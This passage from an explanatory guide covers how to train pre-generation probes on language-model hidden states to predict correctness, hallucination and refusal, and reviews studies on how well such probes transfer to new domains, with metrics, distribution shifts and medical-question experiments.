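# How to Train Probes That Predict a Language Model's Correctness, Hallucination and Refusal on New Domains

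## What does a pre-generation probe predict, and what counts as holding up on a new domain?

A large language model turns a prompt into long lists of numbers before it writes the first word of its reply. A probe is a small classifier, usually logistic regression, that makes a prediction from one of these lists. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. A pre-generation probe uses only a list computed from the prompt to predict whether the model's reply will be correct, hallucinated (fluent but false) or a refusal. Probes can also predict other behaviors. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) predicted from the input tokens alone whether a model would break a required output format.

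A pre-generation probe makes its prediction from one pass over the prompt, so a system can send a question to a stronger model or a person without first spending compute on a bad answer. To train the probe, a developer grades the model's answers to questions with known solutions and uses the grades as labels. The developer then applies the probe to users' questions, which may come from a different domain. A domain is a collection of prompts with its own topics, format and difficulty, and in most studies it is one dataset. The source is the domain or domains used for training, and the target is a domain held out for testing. Probes usually do worse on the target than on the source.

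### Hidden states and the last prompt token

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The model's layers then update these vectors in sequence. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) most closely studies Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 28 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers. This model therefore produces 29 vectors for each prompt token, including the initial one.

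In these models, the state at each token can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so only the state at the last prompt token can reflect the whole prompt. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) read the final position for this reason in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, as does most probing work. The model also computes its first output token from the last layer's state at that position. Chat models wrap the user's text in a template of fixed markers, so the last token may be a question mark in one setup and a template marker in another. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends taking the template into account when choosing positions, since counting back the same number of tokens from the end leads to different kinds of token in different models.

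### Training a probe, step by step

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) gives one of the simplest examples of a pre-generation probe. It studies Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 444 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark.

1. Run the model on every problem and keep its first program.
2. Grade each program with the problem's unit tests: y = 1 for a pass, y = 0 for a fail.
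3. Pass the prompt alone through the model and store the hidden state at the last prompt token. This gives one vector h of 2,560 numbers per problem at each layer under study.
4. Fit p = sigmoid(w·h + b) on part of the problems and score it on the rest.

In the last step, w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as a probability. Fitting searches for the w and b that make p high on the passes and low on the fails, by minimizing the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] plus a penalty on the size of w. This penalty, known as regularization, matters because there are 2,560 weights and only about 355 training problems. Without it, the probe could fit almost any labelling of the training set, including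 a random one. Di Cicco also compresses the vectors before fitting, and learns the compression from the training problems only.

The probe's weight vector w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score rises as h moves along it. A difference-of-means probe computes this direction from two averages, without iterative optimization. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) averaged the hidden states of questions a model answered correctly and subtracted the average for those it answered wrongly to get w. A question's score is how far along w its hidden state lies from the midpoint of the two averages. This score can rank questions, but it is not a probability.

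Much of what a probe predicts depends on how the answers are labeled in step 2. Unit tests can show whether code works, but free-form answers have to be compared with a reference answer or graded by a second model, and someone has to decide how to treat refusals. Kazei had a judge model sort Qwen3-1.7B's answers to 784 questions into 235 correct, 147 refusals and 402 wrong. A correctness probe on those data separates the 235 correct answers from the other 549. A probe that tells coming hallucinations from coming refusals separates the 402 from the 147 and isn't trained on the correct answers. Two papers on "hallucination" may also have trained their probes on different events, because they treat refusals differently. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted "I don't know" as incorrect, whereas *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) left refusals out.

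Random sampling also affects the labels. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero, so the model always picks its most likely token and each question gets one fixed label. At higher temperatures, a single graded answer is a noisy label, and Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* for predicting the share of sampled answers that would be correct instead.

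### Three kinds of probe

A pre-generation probe reads a model's hidden state at the end of a question, such as "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?" from one of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' datasets. The label records whether that model then answers correctly, so the same question can be labeled 1 for one model and 0 for another.

A statement probe reads a prompt that already contains a claim or candidate answer and predicts whether it is true. Poulis and colleagues use sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) uses prompts that give a medical question and a proposed answer, then ask whether the answer is medically correct. Statement probes are easy to confuse with pre-generation probes because both read the end of a prompt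 before the model has generated anything. But a statement probe's label is a fact about medicine or geography, so it is the same for every model.

An answer-side probe reads hidden states from tokens the model has already generated. For example, if a model is asked for the capital of South Carolina and begins its answer with "It is Columbia", the probe of Luo and colleagues reads the state at "Columbia". In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) test readings from before and after the answer on the same questions, calling the first position "to-be-generated" and the second "second-last-token".

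Much of the research on transfer used statement and answer-side probes, and its findings apply only partly to pre-generation probes. One reason is that an answer-side probe has more information. Luo and colleagues found that, for a subset of answers, the probe's prediction barely changed when they deleted the question and ran the model on the answer alone. A pre-generation probe cannot use that signal. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a toy model of 3 million parameters on arithmetic puzzles and probed it throughout its written search for a solution. The probes were above chance early on and reached an AUROC (a ranking score, defined below) of about 0.94 by the end, but that final score can't be used to estimate how well a probe would do from the prompt alone. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a baseline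 that included the end-of-prompt state scored 0.709, and adding hidden states from the first 48 generated tokens raised the score to 0.758, although no answer had yet appeared. The later states also helped to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. A pre-generation probe cannot do this, because both answers follow the same prompt and so get the same score.

Researchers also usually balance the data for statement probes. Mishra and colleagues, for example, pair each fact with one right and one wrong answer, so half the claims are true in every domain. For a pre-generation probe, the share of correct answers is the model's own accuracy, which researchers can't set. The six models tested by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues answered 10.7% to 44.3% of GSM8K's math word problems correctly, and 45.8% to 80.3% of the city questions. Statement-probe experiments with balanced data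 therefore don't test whether a probe fails when the share of correct answers changes between domains.

A probe trained on correctness labels may learn whether the model endorses an answer instead of whether the answer is right. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) compares right answers that the model itself rejects with wrong answers that it endorses. In all eight cross-domain comparisons, even a probe trained without labels for the model's opinion followed that opinion rather than the truth. These probes judge an existing answer, and pre-generation probes may not behave the same way. Findings about how to fit a probe, such as whether a stronger penalty on w helps when data are scarce, probably transfer best between the two kinds, while absolute scores transfer worst.

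### Four ways to score a probe

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives scores of 0.9 and 0.6 to two questions the model answers correctly, and 0.7 and 0.2 to two it answers wrongly. There are four ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, and the correct answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.6 and 0.7. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and an AUROC well below 0.5 means the probe tends to score wrong answers higher than correct ones.

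Calculating accuracy requires a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies the first three scores as "correct" and the 0.2 as "wrong", which is right for three of the four questions. Accuracy also depends on the base rate, the share of prompts on which the behavior occurs. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, always predicting "correct" gives 80% accuracy but an AUROC of 0.5.

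The other two measures concern calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², here (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.04)/4 = 0.175, and lower is better. It reflects ranking as well as calibration, and it depends on the base rate. Always predicting the base rate scores 0.25 where the model is right half the time, but 0.09 where it is right one time in ten. Expected calibration error sorts the predictions into bins, commonly ten of equal width, and averages the absolute difference between the mean prediction and the share of correct answers in each bin, weighted by bin size. Mishra and colleagues cite 0.05 as the level below which people generally call a classifier well calibrated. A low value does not make a probe useful, because a probe that predicts the domain's base rate for every question has an expected calibration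 error of zero but cannot rank the questions.

Halving all four scores, to 0.45, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.1, keeps their order, so AUROC stays at 0.75. But every score now lies below the cutoff, so accuracy drops to two out of four, and the Brier score worsens to 0.231. Something similar happened when Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a pre-generation probe for Ministral 8B on the trivia questions of TriviaQA and applied it to their city questions. AUROC was good, at 0.840, but with the threshold carried over from TriviaQA, accuracy was 0.500, against 0.774 for a probe trained on city questions. (These accuracies appear to be averages over the two classes, in which case a probe that put every question on the same side would score 0.500.) Whether the probe "generalizes" depends on the use. It would work for picking out the riskiest tenth of the city questions, but not for deciding one by one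 which to decline.

### What can change between domains

In a new domain, the prompts can change, which changes the hidden states the probe receives (covariate shift). The base rate can change (prior probability shift). The relation between hidden state and label can also change, so that the same vector goes with success in one domain and failure in another (concept shift). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines these shifts compactly, with x for the input (here the hidden state) and y for the label.

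Pure covariate shift changes the distribution of x but not the probability of y given x. Even so, a linear rule fitted on the source questions can be wrong on the target questions, even if a single nonlinear rule would fit both.

The mildest case is pure prior probability shift, in which the proportions of correctly and wrongly answered questions change but the distribution of hidden states within each group stays the same. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), then change by the same amount for every question, which is the log-odds of the new base rate minus those of the old. If the model is right 80% of the time on the source and 40% on the target, the odds fall by a factor of six, and a prediction of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) should become 0.6 (odds of 1.5 to 1). Only b has to change to correct the predictions, and the direction w and the AUROC stay the same.

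Under concept shift, w itself fails. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) gives an example, apparently with probes that judge supplied answers. Probes trained on the question set TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on the hallucination benchmark HaluEval, worse than guessing. Refitted on HaluEval, they reached 0.99, along a direction almost at right angles to the first. The information was therefore present, but the direction learned from TruthfulQA didn't capture it. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that no training method can protect against every change of this kind, because the source data doesn't reveal how the relation will change. Any method has to assume that some part of the relation stays the same.

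Real datasets usually differ in several ways at once. Mishra and colleagues object that cross-dataset tests mix differences in writing style, topic, how the wrong answers were written, and overall difficulty, so any of these could cause a bad result.

### How much of the target a recipe may use

Some recipes transfer zero-shot, meaning they use no data from the target domain to train the probe or to choose its layer or threshold. The layer is the easiest of the three to get wrong, because trying every layer on the target and reporting the best one uses target labels without appearing to. *DRIFT* (2026) uses layer 19 in every transfer test for this reason. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose their layer on 10,000 TriviaQA questions that they then set aside. Mishra and colleagues kept the layer fixed when they moved to new corpora, but in their tests of writing style they reported the best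 layer for each style, so those scores somewhat overstate zero-shot performance.

Other recipes assume unlabelled prompts from the target domain. A developer needs only to run these prompts through the model and store the hidden states, without grading any answers. That is enough to re-center the vectors, or to train features that don't indicate which domain a question came from. But the developer can't determine the base rate or the relation between hidden state and label from this data.

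A few labels from the target domain make it possible to adapt the probe. Fifty graded answers may be enough for recalibration, which adjusts the scores or the threshold without changing the probe's direction, w. With more labels, one can refit w. A recipe that uses fifty target labels has to beat other uses of the same fifty, because comparing it with a zero-shot probe, which uses no target labels, proves little.

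### The comparison a recipe has to win

The main number reported is usually the transfer gap, which is the probe's score on held-out questions from the source domain minus its score on the target domain. The gap is a poor measure of a training recipe because a recipe can shrink it by doing worse on the source. A recipe should instead be judged by its target score, compared with that of a plainly trained probe with the same access to the target domain.

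The plain probe should have had as much source data as the probe it is compared with. A probe trained on four datasets of 1,000 questions each has four times as much training data as a probe trained on one of them, so if it transfers better, the reason may be the amount of data and not its variety. Mishra and colleagues avoid this problem in their test of mixed writing styles by training both the mixed probe and the textbook-only probe on 400 facts.

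The target also has to remain unused until the final test. Someone who tries ten recipes on one target and publishes the best has used that target as a tuning set, much as if they had chosen the layer on it.

The target-trained ceiling is the score of the same kind of probe trained on labelled data from the target domain. Suppose a recipe lifts the target AUROC from 0.60 to 0.65. If the ceiling is 0.66, the recipe has closed five sixths of the gap and there is little left to gain. If the ceiling is 0.95, it has closed only one seventh. For a fair comparison, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues split each dataset into five parts and score the TriviaQA-trained and target-trained probes on the same held-out questions. A probe trained on a small target set can score lower than one trained on plentiful source data, so the ceiling is not a strict upper limit.

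Small gains also need error bars. The target scores of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probes had standard deviations of up to 0.035 across the five parts, so an improvement of 0.02 on a single target could easily be luck. Adding test questions reduces that noise but cannot show whether the recipe would help on a new domain. The sample size for judging that is the number of held-out domains, which is three or four in many studies.

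## How much does a probe trained on one dataset lose on another?

A probe tested on a new dataset can lose anywhere from none to nearly all of its predictive power. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues provide the most complete zero-shot measurements for pre-generation probes, which they trained on trivia questions and tested on five other datasets. In most models, their probe ranked questions by whether the model would answer correctly, and did so better for questions about cities than for held-out trivia questions, but on math word problems it did little better than guessing.

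### From trivia to cities, medals and math

The experiment covered six open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Ministral 8B, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Each prompt contained three solved examples followed by the question. For each model, the researchers fitted a difference-of-means direction on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to five other datasets. Three have questions with short factual answers, namely the country a city lies in, the birth year of a notable person, and the country that won a given Olympic event. The fourth has simple arithmetic questions such as "What is 5 plus 2?", and the fifth is GSM8K, which has math word problems.

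They compared the probe with two methods that don't use the model's hidden states. One is a classifier trained on the same TriviaQA labels, which reads an embedding of the question (a vector that a separate OpenAI model computes from the text). The other asks the model to state, from 0 to 100%, how likely it is to answer correctly. Averaged over the six models, the AUROC scores are:

| Test dataset | Probe: mean (range) | Question-embedding classifier: mean | Stated confidence: mean |
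|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (source) | 0.78 (0.73–0.83) | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Notable people | 0.75 (0.68–0.83) | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Cities | 0.84 (0.73–0.88) | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 (0.78–0.86) | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 (0.59–0.77) | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 (0.50–0.60) | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On TriviaQA, the embedding classifier beats the probe in five of the six models, but its score drops much more than the probe's on the new factual datasets and falls below chance on arithmetic. The classifier can learn which kinds of trivia a model tends to get wrong, but this helps little on other datasets. Not every model follows the averages. Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence scored 0.913 on arithmetic, compared with 0.835 for the probe, and for Qwen 2.5 7B the embedding classifier beat the probe on medals.

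In five models, the TriviaQA probe scores higher on cities than on TriviaQA, so its transfer gap is negative. Transfer may still have hurt the probe, because city questions may be easier to rank. Probes trained on the city questions reached an accuracy of 0.71 to 0.81 on them, against 0.50 to 0.80 for the TriviaQA probes, although part of this difference comes from badly placed thresholds. On medals, even probes trained on that dataset reached only 0.64 to 0.78, so the low transferred scores are only partly due to transfer.

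Training on more trivia questions would not have helped, because performance was the same with about 2,560 questions as with all 48,540, and the GSM8K score stayed near chance at every training size.

Transfer also depends on the source dataset. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on each dataset in turn, TriviaQA was the best source overall, while directions from the narrower datasets transferred well to some targets and badly to others. Llama 3.3 70B had the most source-target pairs for which transfer worked. The directions from the small datasets were mostly close to orthogonal, as other researchers have found for truth directions across tasks. But the angle between two probes predicts transfer poorly. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) cites a comparison in which the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6% of the variation in transferred AUROC.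 Weighting the cosine by how much the target's hidden states vary in each direction raised this to 98%. Two probes that differ mainly along directions in which the target data barely vary rank the target examples in nearly the same order.

### Why the word problems might fail

The same probe does well on simple sums, so arithmetic itself can't be the obstacle. The prompt's hidden state does contain the information, since probes trained on GSM8K reached an accuracy of 0.65 to 0.67 on that dataset, while the TriviaQA probes scored 0.50. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a pre-generation probe predicted a small math model's success on math problems with an AUROC of 0.84. The choice of layer explains only part of the failure, because even picking the best layer with GSM8K's own labels raised the transferred AUROC to at most 0.68.

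Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models may check factual recall and mathematical reasoning by separate internal mechanisms. Their result is compatible with that, but word problems differ from trivia in other ways: they are longer, they tell a story, and the models got most of them wrong. Llama 3.3 70B solved only 36%. By comparison, *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Phi-3-mini, with about 4 billion parameters, solved 87% of GSM8K when it wrote out its reasoning. The models in the trivia experiment therefore probably answered with little or no written working. If so, the labels record whether a model can do several steps of calculation at once.

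A probe might transfer better or worse to models that reason in writing. One reason to expect worse is that *LLMs Encode Their Failures* found that its probe predicted the success rate of GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, less well at higher reasoning settings.

At least three things could explain when a probe transfers. The source and target might need the same skill, have a similar format, or be similarly difficult for the model. GSM8K differs from TriviaQA in all three respects, so the probe's failure there doesn't show which one matters. Its success on simple arithmetic slightly favors format over subject matter, because adding two numbers isn't trivia but the questions and answers are just as short. The skill explanation is still possible, though, since a large model may recall the answer to "5 plus 2" much as it recalls a capital city.

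### Transfer can survive a large change in difficulty

The best evidence against the difficulty explanation comes from an answer-side probe. Davidov and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict, from the hidden state at every token of a written solution, whether the final answer would be right. A system can then stop the model when the predicted chance of success gets too low. They trained this probe on GSM8K and tested it zero-shot on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, and then did the reverse.

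The results are reported as curves of selective accuracy, the share of correct answers among the problems on which the system lets the model finish, and no AUROC is given. On OlympiadBench, the probe trained on GSM8K nearly matched one trained on OlympiadBench itself, whatever share of problems the system stopped. The probe trained on OlympiadBench fell slightly further short when tested on GSM8K. Both transferred probes beat every competing method, including methods trained on the target dataset.

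The two models in this test solved 87% and 88% of GSM8K but only 16% and 43% of OlympiadBench, so a probe can transfer between datasets of very different difficulty. Both datasets consist of math problems with written solutions, so the result doesn't distinguish between skill and format as explanations for the transfer. It also doesn't show that a pre-generation probe would transfer as well, because this probe uses the written solution. When the system stopped 90% of OlympiadBench problems, Phi-3-mini got 64% of the rest right with this probe trained on OlympiadBench, compared with 34% with the best method that used only the prompt.

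Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, ran a similar test with more datasets. Reasoning models often reach several candidate answers before settling on one. The researchers split each chain of reasoning at phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively", had another model grade the candidate answer in each part, and trained a probe on the last layer's state at the end of the part. These are therefore answer-side probes as well. Besides GSM8K, they used the harder MATH dataset, problems from the AIME competition, and a set of logic puzzles called KnowLogic. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's output, the AUROC scores are:

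| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Same dataset as the test | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Between GSM8K and MATH, the probe loses at most 0.04 in AUROC. Moving to AIME hurts its calibration more than its ranking. The probe trained on MATH loses 0.04 in AUROC on AIME, but its expected calibration error there is 0.28, compared with 0.10 for a probe trained on AIME. In the training data, 77% of candidate answers were correct on MATH and only 35% on AIME, so a probe trained on MATH would tend to predict success too often. The AIME test has only 30 problems, so small differences in the AIME results mean little.

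### Logic, law and science

In the table above, the probe trained on logic puzzles loses 0.05 on GSM8K and 0.10 on MATH. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their probes don't transfer reliably between logic and mathematics. However, the puzzles are multiple-choice and the math problems call for a free answer, so the loss could come from the change in skill or the change in format. In the other direction, scores on KnowLogic are low even for a probe trained on the puzzles themselves, which reaches only 0.67. The probe trained on MATH scores 0.63 there, a loss of 0.04.

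The pattern is also less tidy in the other five models. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's output, the logic probe scored 0.83 on GSM8K and 0.89 on MATH. With QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, even the probe trained on MATH scored just 0.55 on GSM8K. (The paper's transfer tables for these five models all repeat the same in-domain scores, apparently by mistake, so they can't be used to work out how much each probe lost.)

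Classifiers that use individual neurons instead of whole hidden states lose much more on average. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in six domains: trivia, law, finance, science, moral judgment and code. For every neuron in certain parts of the model, they multiplied its activation by the size of its output weights. They then trained a logistic regression on these values, with a penalty that sets most of the regression's weights to zero, leaving a small set of "hallucination neurons". The activations apparently come from the answer. Mean AUROC was 0.783 when the training and test domains were the same and 0.563 when they differed. It fell for every model, by 0.16 to 0.29.

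Only law and science transferred reasonably well to each other, with 0.698 from law to science and 0.722 from science to law. Vaddi and Vaddi think this may be because both involve structured reasoning. But these are the only two multiple-choice datasets of the six, so their shared format explains the result equally well. The financial task is to classify the sentiment of a sentence, and the moral and code tasks require a two-way judgment. "Hallucination" in this study therefore means any wrong answer, and the six domains differ in task at least as much as in subject. The matrix is good evidence that such classifiers don't work across unrelated tasks, but weak evidence that a developer needs separate detectors for legal and financial questions of the same form.

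A shared format may not be enough for transfer either. The moral and code datasets both have two possible answers, yet classifiers trained on one and tested on the other scored only 0.530 and 0.508. Code is a poor test case, though, since even classifiers trained on it reached only 0.585.

Some transfers were far below chance, such as 0.210 from code to moral judgment in one model. Vaddi and Vaddi infer that neurons associated with errors in one domain are associated with correct answers in another. Another possible explanation is that the classifier partly detects which answer the model gave. If a model's errors are mostly "yes" on one dataset and mostly "no" on another, a classifier trained on the first would rank the answers in the second in reverse order. The test sets are also small, with 26 to 264 answers each, and the 0.210 result comes from 66.

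### Losses between datasets with the same task

Probes can transfer poorly even between datasets that share a skill and format, such as sets of short factual questions. Kazei trained probes to predict correctness before the model generates an answer, and tested them on three such sets: his own benchmark, TriviaQA, and PopQA, which asks about entities of varying popularity. He measured how far each probe's accuracy exceeded that of always predicting the target dataset's more common outcome. For Llama 3.2 3B, this margin was 18.9 percentage points within a dataset and 15.2 after transfer, so 81% of it remained. For Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, the average margin after transfer was negative. Qwen's margin was already small within datasets, but Gemma's was substantial, and its probe did especially badly in two transfers to PopQA.

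The same three datasets thus gave opposite results in different models, which the datasets alone can't explain. Some of Gemma's failure may come from a change in base rate, though, rather than a bad ranking. Llama refused 63% of the PopQA questions, and Kazei counts refusals as incorrect, so a probe could do well partly by detecting them. When he removed refusals, about 83% of Llama's advantage over text-based predictors remained, but he measured this within datasets, so it doesn't show what carried over between them.

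Answer-side results also show that a shared task is weak evidence that a probe will transfer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes only on RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs with hallucination labels, and tested them on HaluEval. They scored 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering, mostly higher than on RAGTruth, but lost 0.10 to 0.17 on summarization, even though RAGTruth also contains summaries.

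*TriLens* (2026) found more typical losses across four hallucination benchmarks, where the scores of three detectors that use a model's internal states fell from 0.778 to 0.678, from 0.825 to 0.738, and from 0.907 to 0.848. The loss can also be nearly complete. In *The Confidence Manifold*, probes trained on TruthfulQA averaged 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets, depending on the model, while probes refitted on those datasets scored 0.61 to 0.96.

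TruthfulQA is an unusual source because its questions invite answers based on common misconceptions. It worked much better as a source when the target's questions did the same. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained answer-side detectors for six models on an Arabic translation of TruthfulQA and tested them on HalluScore, an Arabic benchmark that also uses misconceptions. The detectors combine attention patterns, token probabilities and measures of how the hidden state changes from layer to layer. For four of the models, the transferred detector beat one trained on HalluScore itself. Detectors transferred from HalluScore to the translated TruthfulQA did worse than those trained on the translation for all six models, by 0.07 on average.

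The paper attributes this asymmetry to HalluScore's harder and more ambiguous questions, which make it a noisier training set, but a shortage of correct answers may be a simpler explanation. For Phi-4-mini, whose AUROC rose from 0.570 to 0.718, the other reported scores imply that only about nine of the 206 test answers were correct. A training set with the same proportions would have fewer than 30 correct answers, so the detector trained on HalluScore is a poor estimate of the best achievable AUROC. A handful of test answers could also produce much of the apparent gain.

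Alansari and colleagues also kept the task and format nearly fixed by training on TruthfulQA in English or Arabic and testing on the same questions in the other language. Averaged over the six models, AUROC was 0.12 lower than with target-language training when they moved from English to Arabic, and 0.13 lower in the other direction. For SILMA, a model specialized in Arabic, AUROC fell below chance both ways. These losses are larger than the average losses between the two Arabic datasets, even though the researchers gave the detector some help by rescaling its inputs using unlabelled test data. The detectors should have lost much less if only the task and its format mattered, although translation can change how hard a question is for a model, so the test doesn't fully control for difficulty.

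## Which change breaks the probe, and is it reading more than question difficulty?

The right fix for a failure like that of the trivia probes on GSM8K depends on its cause. If an unfamiliar writing style causes the loss, adding rewritten prompts to the training data may help, but if the probe has learned a shortcut, such as text length, more data with the same shortcut won't. Mishra and colleagues made the most careful attempt to change one thing at a time, although they used statement probes and only medical questions.

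### Style, specialty and corpus

They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set modeled on the US medical licensing exam, and paired each with its correct answer and one wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's everyday language, clinical shorthand and internet slang. The textbook question "What is the most frequently encountered etiology of right-sided heart failure?" becomes "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" in clinical shorthand. For each of four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they trained a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last question token, using the textbook versions of 400 questions. They tested it on the other 100 questions in all four styles.

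To isolate specialty, they kept the textbook style, trained on seven medical specialties and tested on eight others, repeating this with five random divisions. To isolate the corpus, they applied the MedQA probe unchanged to MMLU-medical, the medical part of a general knowledge benchmark, and to MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The mean AUROC scores over the four models are:

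| What changed | Before | After | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.784 | 0.753 | 0.031 |
| Writing style | 0.780 | 0.685 | 0.095 |
| Corpus: MMLU-medical | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| Corpus: MedMCQA | 0.776 | 0.561 | 0.21 |

The drop from a change of style grew to 0.160 when the researchers chose the layer using only textbook items instead of picking the best layer for each style. That is larger than the drop on MMLU-medical, so only the drop on MedMCQA is clearly larger than the drop from a change of style.

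Clinical notes caused the largest style loss, 0.144, compared with 0.079 for slang and 0.047 for patients' language. The result doesn't depend much on Claude's writing style, since rewrites by Gemini 3 Flash gave a mean drop of 0.079. The researchers also tested the probes on 84 questions that people had posted on Reddit. The probes for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B scored 0.695 and 0.680, not far below their scores on Claude's imitation of patients, but those for the two smaller Gemma models scored only 0.542 and 0.606.

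### What went wrong on MedMCQA

MedMCQA questions average about 14 words, whereas MedQA questions describe a patient at length. To test whether this difference caused the failure, Mishra and colleagues had Claude expand 100 MedMCQA questions into MedQA-style case descriptions without changing the answers. The probe scored 0.559 on the expanded questions and 0.561 on the originals. The combined effects of specialty and style are also smaller than the drop on MedMCQA. By elimination, the researchers attribute the drop to how the exam writers constructed the items, most plausibly the wrong answer options.

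Answer length may be a simpler contributor, according to an appendix to the same study. Claude tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones, so a classifier that only counts words scored 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten MedQA items, compared with the probe's averages of 0.63 to 0.78 across the four styles. On the original MedMCQA answers, counting words scored 0.52. A probe trained on the rewritten items could therefore have learned partly to detect length, and would lose that advantage on any corpus that Claude hadn't rewritten. When Claude rewrote the MedMCQA answers as well as the questions, the MedQA probe's score rose to 0.727.

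Mishra and colleagues argue that length doesn't affect their comparisons because they built all the inputs in the same way. They did so for the styles and specialties, but the MedMCQA answers, and apparently the MMLU ones, kept their original wording. A fairer baseline for both corpora is a probe trained and tested on MedQA's original answers, which scored 0.653. Against that baseline, moving to MMLU-medical doesn't lower the score, and moving to MedMCQA lowers it by about 0.09. Length doesn't fully explain the probes' performance, though, because counting words scores only 0.51 on the Reddit items, where the two larger models' probes still did fairly well.

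### Three remedies from the medical study

The first remedy is to train on all four styles. With the number of questions held at 400, this raised AUROC by an average of 0.061 on the three non-textbook styles and lowered it by at most 0.033 on textbook items. Both probes used the layer that was best for textbook items. When the layer could vary by style, the implied gain was only about 0.033, so a better choice of layer would have given part of the benefit. Mixing styles also mattered less than which style the probe was trained on. Averaged over the four styles, a probe trained on patients' language alone scored 0.728, compared with 0.729 for the mixture and 0.709 for textbook prose.

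Replacing logistic regression with a difference-of-means probe reduced the average style drop from 0.095 to 0.075. Part of this reduction only reflects the simpler probe's lower starting score, which was about 0.02 below the logistic probe's on textbook items. Its real advantage was on clinical notes, where it scored 0.070 higher. Mishra and colleagues think the L2 penalty on the weights tied the logistic probe too closely to textbook data. However, as this penalty grows, the direction of a logistic probe trained on balanced classes approaches the difference of means, so the penalty may have been too weak. The study tried only one strength. A small neural network, which can learn curved boundaries, scored 0.037 higher on average than the logistic probe, but their confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of 16 combinations of model and style.

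The third remedy keeps the probe's direction and corrects its probabilities. The raw scores had a mean expected calibration error of 0.341. Platt scaling, which passes the scores through a fitted sigmoid, cut this to 0.135. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, reduced it only to 0.234, probably because it is more flexible and had only about 100 labelled items to fit. Only one of the 16 combinations got below 0.05. The researchers apparently fitted a separate correction for each style, so these results use target labels.

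A developer without target labels would have trouble setting a threshold. For Llama-3-8B, the best cutoff was 0.64 on textbook items, 0.97 on patients' language, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04 on slang. Many raw scores lie almost exactly at 0 or 1, which also suggests that the penalty was too weak.

### A pre-generation probe can only rank questions by difficulty

In the medical data, every question appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, so a probe gains nothing from detecting that a question is hard. A pre-generation probe has only the question to go on. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula that makes the consequence clear:

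AUROC = λ × AUROC_within + (1 − λ) × AUROC_between

AUROC is computed over pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. λ is the share of pairs in which both answers belong to the same question. AUROC_within is the AUROC on those pairs, and AUROC_between is the AUROC on the rest. A pre-generation probe gives every answer to a question the same score, so its AUROC_within is exactly 0.5. If the model answers each question once, as in most of the experiments so far, λ is zero and AUROC equals AUROC_between.

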